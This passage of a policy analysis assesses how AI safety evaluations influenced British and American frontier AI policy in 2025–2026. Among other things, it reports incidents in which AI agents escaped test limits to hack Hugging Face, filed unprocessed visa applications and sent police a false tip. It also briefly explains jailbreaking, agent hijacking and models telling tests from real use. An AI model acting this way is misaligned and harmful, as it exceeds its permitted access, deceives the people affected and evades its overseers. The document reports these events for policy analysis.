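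Cyber Shield has the closest connection to the events of that spring. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the NCSC first announced it in May. That month the director of GCHQ said her agency had developed a blueprint for AI-based cyber defence "in the past few months", according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). This appears to be the same project. Mythos may have hastened the work, but GCHQ could have begun it before April.

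### AISI's part and Anthropic's

Anthropic's announcement explains the timing of the British response better than AISI's test does. British regulators had begun their talks before AISI published its results. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada had all held emergency meetings about the model before the planned briefing for British banks, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. AISI also depended on Anthropic for access to the model.

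AISI contributed by checking the claims of a company that benefits from a reputation for powerful models. If AISI had found little improvement, Kendall and Jarvis could hardly have written the letter they did. They might still have written to business, as ministers had done in October 2025, but they would have had less to say about AI. The test probably shaped how they described the threat. The evidence falls short of the counterfactual grade because there is no earlier draft to compare with the letter.

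The ministers also called the doubling figure "significant", which is some evidence that the finding influenced them. But neither said it had changed a decision, and Kendall was praising an institute in her own department.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Grade for AISI's work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talks between financial regulators and the NCSC | By 12 April | None | AISI had not yet published, though it may have shared results privately |
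| Open letter from Kendall and Jarvis | 15 April | Carried-over content | They used AISI's comparison with earlier models and its doubling times |
| Horne's letter | 15 April | Sequence at most | It appeared in the same week as AISI's results |
| Ofcom's letter | 21 April | Carried-over content | Ofcom cited the test and repeated its main finding, probably through the ministers' letter |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge and £90 million | 22 April | Citation | Jarvis mentioned the test, but the pledge reused older requests |
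| Bank of England's warnings to financial firms | 23 April and 15 May | Sequence | The Bank also sought information from Anthropic |
| Possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 12 October | Sequence | Later incidents explain them better |
| Budget money for AISI and cyber defence | October | Sequence | Later incidents may explain much of it |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Unpublished in late November | None | The government had planned it before the test |

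## The British frontier AI bill promised in 2024

In its 2024 election manifesto the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election, but by early December 2026 its ministers had not introduced a bill. Over the same period Britain paid for or produced many of the reports on frontier AI. Ministers did not dispute the evidence of risk, but they usually responded to MPs and peers who asked for a law by pointing to AISI's work.

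### Two years of delay

Labour made the promise in its June 2024 manifesto, a month after the interim International AI Safety Report was published. The report may have encouraged the promise, but the only evidence is the order of events. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the promise as an attempt to close a gap left by the previous government, which had founded AISI and hosted the Bletchley summit but had not regulated the development of frontier AI.

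The new government was vaguer in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

Kyle also promised to consult "shortly" on the proposals. More than a year later, the PoliticsHome opinion piece *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* complained that his department had still not held the consultation. Its author had asked for a date in a written question, and the department had replied with a general statement of policy.

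In October 2025 a witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, UK Parliament transcript, 2025). The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

By January 2026 ministers had stopped promising a bill. When asked about regulation, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions of Parliament (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In July, a minister who was asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords mentioned a different measure, the "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

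### Growth, Washington and copyright

Economic growth was the most openly stated of the government's competing priorities. Nine days after the King's Speech, ministers announced an action plan for AI and described its economic benefits as opportunities that Britain must not miss (UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI partly because a government can pursue growth and still regulate a handful of developers. But ministers who wanted investment from those developers had a motive to delay the bill.

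The election of President Trump in November 2024 gave ministers another reason to delay the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had done so to align with his administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The article relied on unnamed Labour sources, but its account is consistent with Britain's refusal that month to sign the Paris summit statement. AISI also needed American companies to keep giving it access to their models, so ministers may have worried that a binding law would damage that cooperation.

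In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety. This tied the rules for frontier developers to a bitter dispute over whether AI companies could train models on books, music and images without permission. Six months later his successor, Liz Kendall, was still updating Parliament on the dispute in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025).

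By autumn 2026 Narayan was using copyright as an argument against a frontier AI bill. He told the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

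John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission mainly risks being sued. The argument also has little bearing on models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and British businesses can use them wherever the training happened.

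### From safety to security

In February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI's name changed more than its work, since its first published tests had already covered several of these risks. But ministers had made clear which risks they expected the institute to measure, and its results were likely to be of little help to anyone who wanted a law against discrimination by AI.

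AISI's renaming does not explain why the government introduced no narrow bill on weapons, hacking or loss of control. AISI's evidence on these subjects grew stronger after February 2025, and the government had an obvious justification for binding rules because it called these subjects matters of national security.

### How Parliament used the evidence

MPs and peers kept raising the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked ministers for their view of the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

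The witness at the human rights committee's hearing in October 2025 made the most direct use of a scanning report, complaining that ministers had announced no plan to deal with the broad range of risks in "their own International AI Safety Report". The challenge was fair, since the government had commissioned the report, but ministers could ignore its findings without rejecting any advice. On 14 September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

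In July OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, giving MPs more dramatic evidence than any report. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the incident.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who sat on the human rights committee, went further and proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government called a ban the wrong approach but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

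The most detailed case for a law is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator, so companies can refuse to let it test a model before release, keep an incident to themselves or disregard its risk assessments. The committee also argued that safeguards would help growth, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

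A House of Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could pause dangerous training or block a release. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own definition of "unsafe".

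### Ministers accepted the evidence

Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026 shows that the government accepted the risk but had no bill. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He used AISI's work more carefully than the ministers had in their April letter.

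He also accepted that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if it improved faster than the means of controlling it. But he played down the summer's incidents, saying that they had all happened during testing or development and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. That is also an argument for making good practice compulsory, since some of the world's best-resourced developers had not followed it.

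Narayan listed spending, security guidance and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but did not mention a law on frontier developers. Two weeks later he told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). He added that laws were not enough, citing Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833. The example supports the case for a law as much as his case for expert institutions, because the inspectors had factory laws to enforce. AISI, by contrast, cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

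Ministers had been giving similar answers all year, including in the Commons exchange in May that Westminster Brief reproduces.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What ministers said about new law | What they said about AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Written answer | They would not speculate | It had deepened understanding of critical risks |
| 20 May | Commons question | They favoured rules on how people use AI | It gave government deep expertise |
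| 16 July | Lords question | They were preparing a bill to support growth | It gave government the best understanding of models |
| 7 September | Statement on incidents | They mentioned no frontier AI bill | It would supply evidence for security rules |
| 12 October | Narayan's speech | They would legislate "wherever necessary" | It would help to shape technical standards |

### The letter of November 2026

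Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, gave much stronger evidence of AISI's influence on 30 November. He read parts of a letter from the institute aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

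Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness by developers, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He said this intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", as well as from talks with AI companies and other leaders. His account reaches the grade of testimony. It is more specific than Sunak's praise for the Bletchley papers because Burnham named the institute as a source of his proposals.

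The letter probably changed little, because it arrived only the day before the hearing. AISI could have influenced Burnham through earlier briefings. Another likely influence was a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had made possible. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The events of November may explain the urgency of his language, but he had already promised in September to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

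His warning did not lead to a frontier AI bill either. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, a planned G20 agreement called the Manchester Compact, and work by AISI on international standards. The only bill it mentioned was the cyber security bill. Inc. Russia reported that AISI was planning voluntary standards for the industry, although AISI warned in its letter that outsiders often could not check whether developers were managing risks properly. The plan does not show that AISI's staff thought voluntary standards were enough, because a government institute is unlikely to call publicly for a law that ministers have not proposed.

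### Failure, choice or delay

The reports did not lead to a law, but this doesn't show that ministers found them unpersuasive. Labour had promised binding rules before most of the reports came out, and its commitment weakened while the evidence grew stronger, so something other than the evidence must have driven the change. The most likely reasons in 2025 are concerns about economic growth and relations with Washington. The copyright dispute also made a bill harder to write.

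Ministers' answers in 2026 suggest that they had come to rely on testing and voluntary access in place of a law. If so, AISI's work made it easier to do without a bill, because ministers could use it to show that they were taking the risks seriously, which would be symbolic use. However, they may never have decided to do without a bill. It could have been put off as ministers changed, with each new minister citing AISI because it was the best answer available.

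It is too early to judge Burnham's government, which had been in office for less than five months at the time of the hearing. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted he had needed persuading even to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, so his views had changed. But his recent arrival does not explain why the previous ministers let two years pass without delivering the promised bill.

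Dated drafts of the bill and the accompanying advice would be the most useful evidence of why it stalled. If ministers shelved a finished draft soon after the American election, the change of US administration was probably the main reason. If officials advised them that AISI already had the access it needed, the government deliberately chose to rely on voluntary testing, partly because of the institute's experience. Kyle or his former officials could also explain what changed.

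It would also help to know whether any developer has refused AISI access to an important model. If one has, and ministers still see no need for a law, it would be hard to believe that they rely on voluntary access because it works. The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. A bill in the next King's Speech would suggest that the reports had a delayed effect, especially if ministers used AISI's findings to decide which models the bill should cover.

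## The United States: evaluation reports, changes of government and incidents

American policy on frontier AI changed direction several times, while British ministers kept their testing institute and put off a law. There is little sign that a scanning report caused any of the American changes. Elections best explain the decisions of 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration mostly reacted to AI companies' announcements about their own models.

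### The evaluator under two presidents

President Biden founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. A few days earlier, he had signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, so officials must have written nearly all of it before the British discussion papers came out in the last week of October.

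Biden's order required companies to share safety test results with the government (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The first full International AI Safety Report came out nine days later, too late to influence the decision. The American and British institutes had tested models together in late 2024, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal before then.

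The institute continued after the order ended, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *ICYMI* (2025) reproduces his statement. CIO Dive quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He was objecting to the previous government's policy, not to the institute's test findings.

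Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI was to examine foreign influence spread through "adversaries' AI systems", as well as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both had a point, because the tests for weapons and hacking continued, but the government had added foreign models as a target and dropped the word "safety".

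The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal evaluations of Chinese models. As a policy document, it had little need of technical evidence. In Chiang's copy of the plan, the first two footnotes cite Trump's order of January 2025 and Vice-President Vance's speech at the Paris summit.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI carried out the task quickly, releasing an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 (Werner, 2025, *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*). According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

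The American models did better on nearly all of the tests, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and to hijack. Jailbreaking a model means getting round its safeguards with carefully worded prompts. Hijacking an AI agent means planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker instead of its user. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

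CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models cost more to use, despite the company's reputation for low prices. This is possible because a weaker model may need more text or more attempts to finish the same task.

The choice of models partly favoured the American side, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 in January and R1-0528 in May. The comparison with V3.1, also from August, is fairer. The test of political narratives shows that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese propaganda, but it was built around one government's claims, so it cannot establish which models are more politically reliable in general.

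CAISI also drew conclusions that went beyond its measurements. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that security flaws and censorship may endanger national security. That depends on who uses the models and for what, which the benchmarks do not measure. The evaluation called such models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. This wording matches the language of Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, and it makes the document read partly as an argument for American products.

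The best-known restrictions on DeepSeek came at least seven months before CAISI's evaluation, so the evaluation cannot have influenced them. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. All four were mainly worried that the app sends users' data to China, which was not one of the problems CAISI tested.

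It is unclear whether any later restriction relied on the evaluation. Lutnick made the clearest official use of it when he warned that relying on DeepSeek's models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This was symbolic use, because CAISI is part of his department and he had told it to examine adversaries' AI. The evaluation may have had more effect on companies choosing a model, although DeepSeek's models were quickly becoming more popular, with downloads up nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

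### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The administration's attitude to testing changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May CAISI made its testing agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity, and four days later he issued a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described both as a shift to a more cautious, custodial stance.

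The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, the order also requires agencies to develop a classified method for measuring a model's cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws.

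Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called the order a good step but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that the order gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) so much discretion that the government could punish companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

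The plans for the order followed Anthropic's announcement, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Geo News goes further, saying that concerns over Mythos triggered the order. The British test of Mythos also came out in April, and American officials may have read it, but the US Treasury secretary was already warning bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises the AI industry's talent and the removal of regulation in its opening section.

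Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order, with different terms, on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the ceremony after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former AI czar David Sacks. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

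The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, when some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. The evidence that lobbying shortened the review is close to the counterfactual grade, because it includes two dated texts, a known intervention between them and the president's own explanation. There is no comparable evidence that any scanning report shaped federal policy.

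The commerce secretary may have been added because of CAISI's experience, since the department already ran voluntary tests before release. An ordinary dispute over which department would be involved could equally explain it. Commerce got a secondary role. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

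Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year (Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026)). His criticism is fair regarding government access to models, although Biden's order required companies to share results and Trump's makes sharing voluntary.

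The new system is also harder to study because the benchmarks are secret and the White House framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in September, when campaigners were asking for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If officials now delay a release because of an NSA test, the public may never learn of it.

### An evaluator that stopped publishing

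A small budget and changes of leadership left CAISI poorly equipped to supply public evidence in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story republished by HeadTopics. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then filled the post temporarily.

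At some point before August the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies it evaluates, had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so staff losses, secrecy or political pressure could explain why the reports stopped.

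The centre's independence was also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) cites two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that a closer connection might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, which would make the centre's influence harder to trace, because officials would be more likely to use its findings and outsiders would be less likely to see them.

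Some technical work continued in public. In July NIST opened a platform that grades models on private data, presumably so that developers cannot train on the answers (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon.

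These evaluation tools and methods are useful to other testers, but a minister or senator cannot learn from them whether a particular new model is dangerous. The methods also lagged behind the technology. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the HeadTopics copy, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made while making it.

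### The response to the incidents

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered real computer systems without permission. Several federal bodies reacted over the following months. When they gave a reason, they cited the incidents or the companies' disclosures.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and congressional committees among the bodies investigating harms from AI. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff relied on government tests, company disclosures or press reports. Members of Congress asked about CAISI's reports because there were none, and they evidently thought such reports would be useful.

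On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to put these steps into law.

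The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which closely describes what had happened in July. They also cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the three subjects in CAISI's 2025 instructions, but by 2026 nearly every company policy and government report on frontier AI included them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently supported outside evaluation. The Associated Press also connects Trump's policy changes with the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI. The wording of the controls could reflect any of these influences, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

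Ten days later the administration took a firmer line. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which the department had processed. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had just created, announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm.

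*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the group's full statement. The statement mentions Anthropic's disclosure that day and the companies' agreement with the White House, but no government test or report. The officials said the disclosure "underscores precisely why" Trump had set up their group. By the standard used for scanning reports, this is testimony that a company's own disclosure had influence, and the timing supports it.

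The officials called notification "not optional" but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week they adopted a charter that, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, proposes to examine whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches. This suggests that their earlier demand had not created a legal duty to do so.

The same group is now producing its own scanning report. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to advise Trump on the risks of AI and the consequences of excessive regulation. It has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks, who lobbied against the May draft, now sits on what appears to be the same council.

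Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Members of Congress had begun drafting one before the July disclosures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. By late October Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluation. The incidents may have given these bills a better chance, but they did not prompt the idea of a federal law.

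### What earlier reports had warned of

Several reports had described the general danger, but not which safeguards would fail or when. The British papers of 2023 discussed AI systems that act against people's wishes, and by February 2026 the International AI Safety Report was warning that models could often distinguish tests from real use. An official who had read both would have had reason to doubt that a test environment would contain a capable agent.

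NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people on 14 May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed why a compromised AI agent is hard to contain. Disconnecting the affected computer, the usual response to a break-in, may not be enough because the agent may hold passwords for other services and keep working through them. Defenders therefore also have to cancel its credentials. Participants also asked for better contract terms on when a supplier must report an incident.

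NIST published its report on the workshop only in November, after the July disclosures, the accord and the demand for incident reports. It is hard to argue that the warning made the White House respond faster, because the accord came about two months after the July disclosures and the demand for reports came a day after Anthropic contacted the State Department.

The reports also had little influence on the content of the response. British papers had criticised developers since 2023 for testing their own models without agreed standards, and the UN panel had repeated the criticism in July. But under the accord, the companies are still largely responsible for checking themselves. The auditors are independent, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role would be left for government testers if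 companies set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders.

The demand for incident reports resembles the mandatory reporting that California's experts recommended in June 2025. But the federal statement gives no deadline more specific than "immediately" and no list of reportable incidents, which officials working from the California report would probably have included.

Because of the workshop, NIST plans to update its security guidance and write new recommendations on agents to address the gaps that participants identified. The result is modest, and NIST was acting on its own report, but this is the most direct link in the federal record between a warning and an official response.

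| Decision | Date | Grade for scanning reports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the founding of the US institute | October and November 2023 | Sequence | The British papers came out only days earlier |
| Repeal of Biden's order | January 2025 | Sequence | The Republican platform had promised it |
| First restrictions on DeepSeek | January and February 2025 | None for CAISI's evaluation | They came at least seven months before it |
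| Renaming as CAISI | June 2025 | Sequence | Lutnick objected to the previous government's policy |
| Call to evaluate Chinese models | July 2025 | Sequence | It led to the DeepSeek evaluation, not the reverse |
| CAISI's testing agreements | May 2026 | Sequence | Mythos and changes of staff explain them equally well |
| Executive order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | Sequence | It followed Anthropic's announcement, and lobbying changed its terms |
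| FTC and congressional inquiries | 2026 | Sequence at most | The FTC's evidence is confidential, and Congress asked why reports had stopped |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Sequence | Its wording fits the July incidents and the companies' own proposals |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Sequence | It followed the accord, and officials linked it to the incidents |
| Demand for incident reports | 9 October 2026 | Sequence | The statement cites Anthropic's disclosure |
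| NIST's planned guidance on AI incidents | November 2026 | Citation | NIST linked it to the gaps found at its May workshop |
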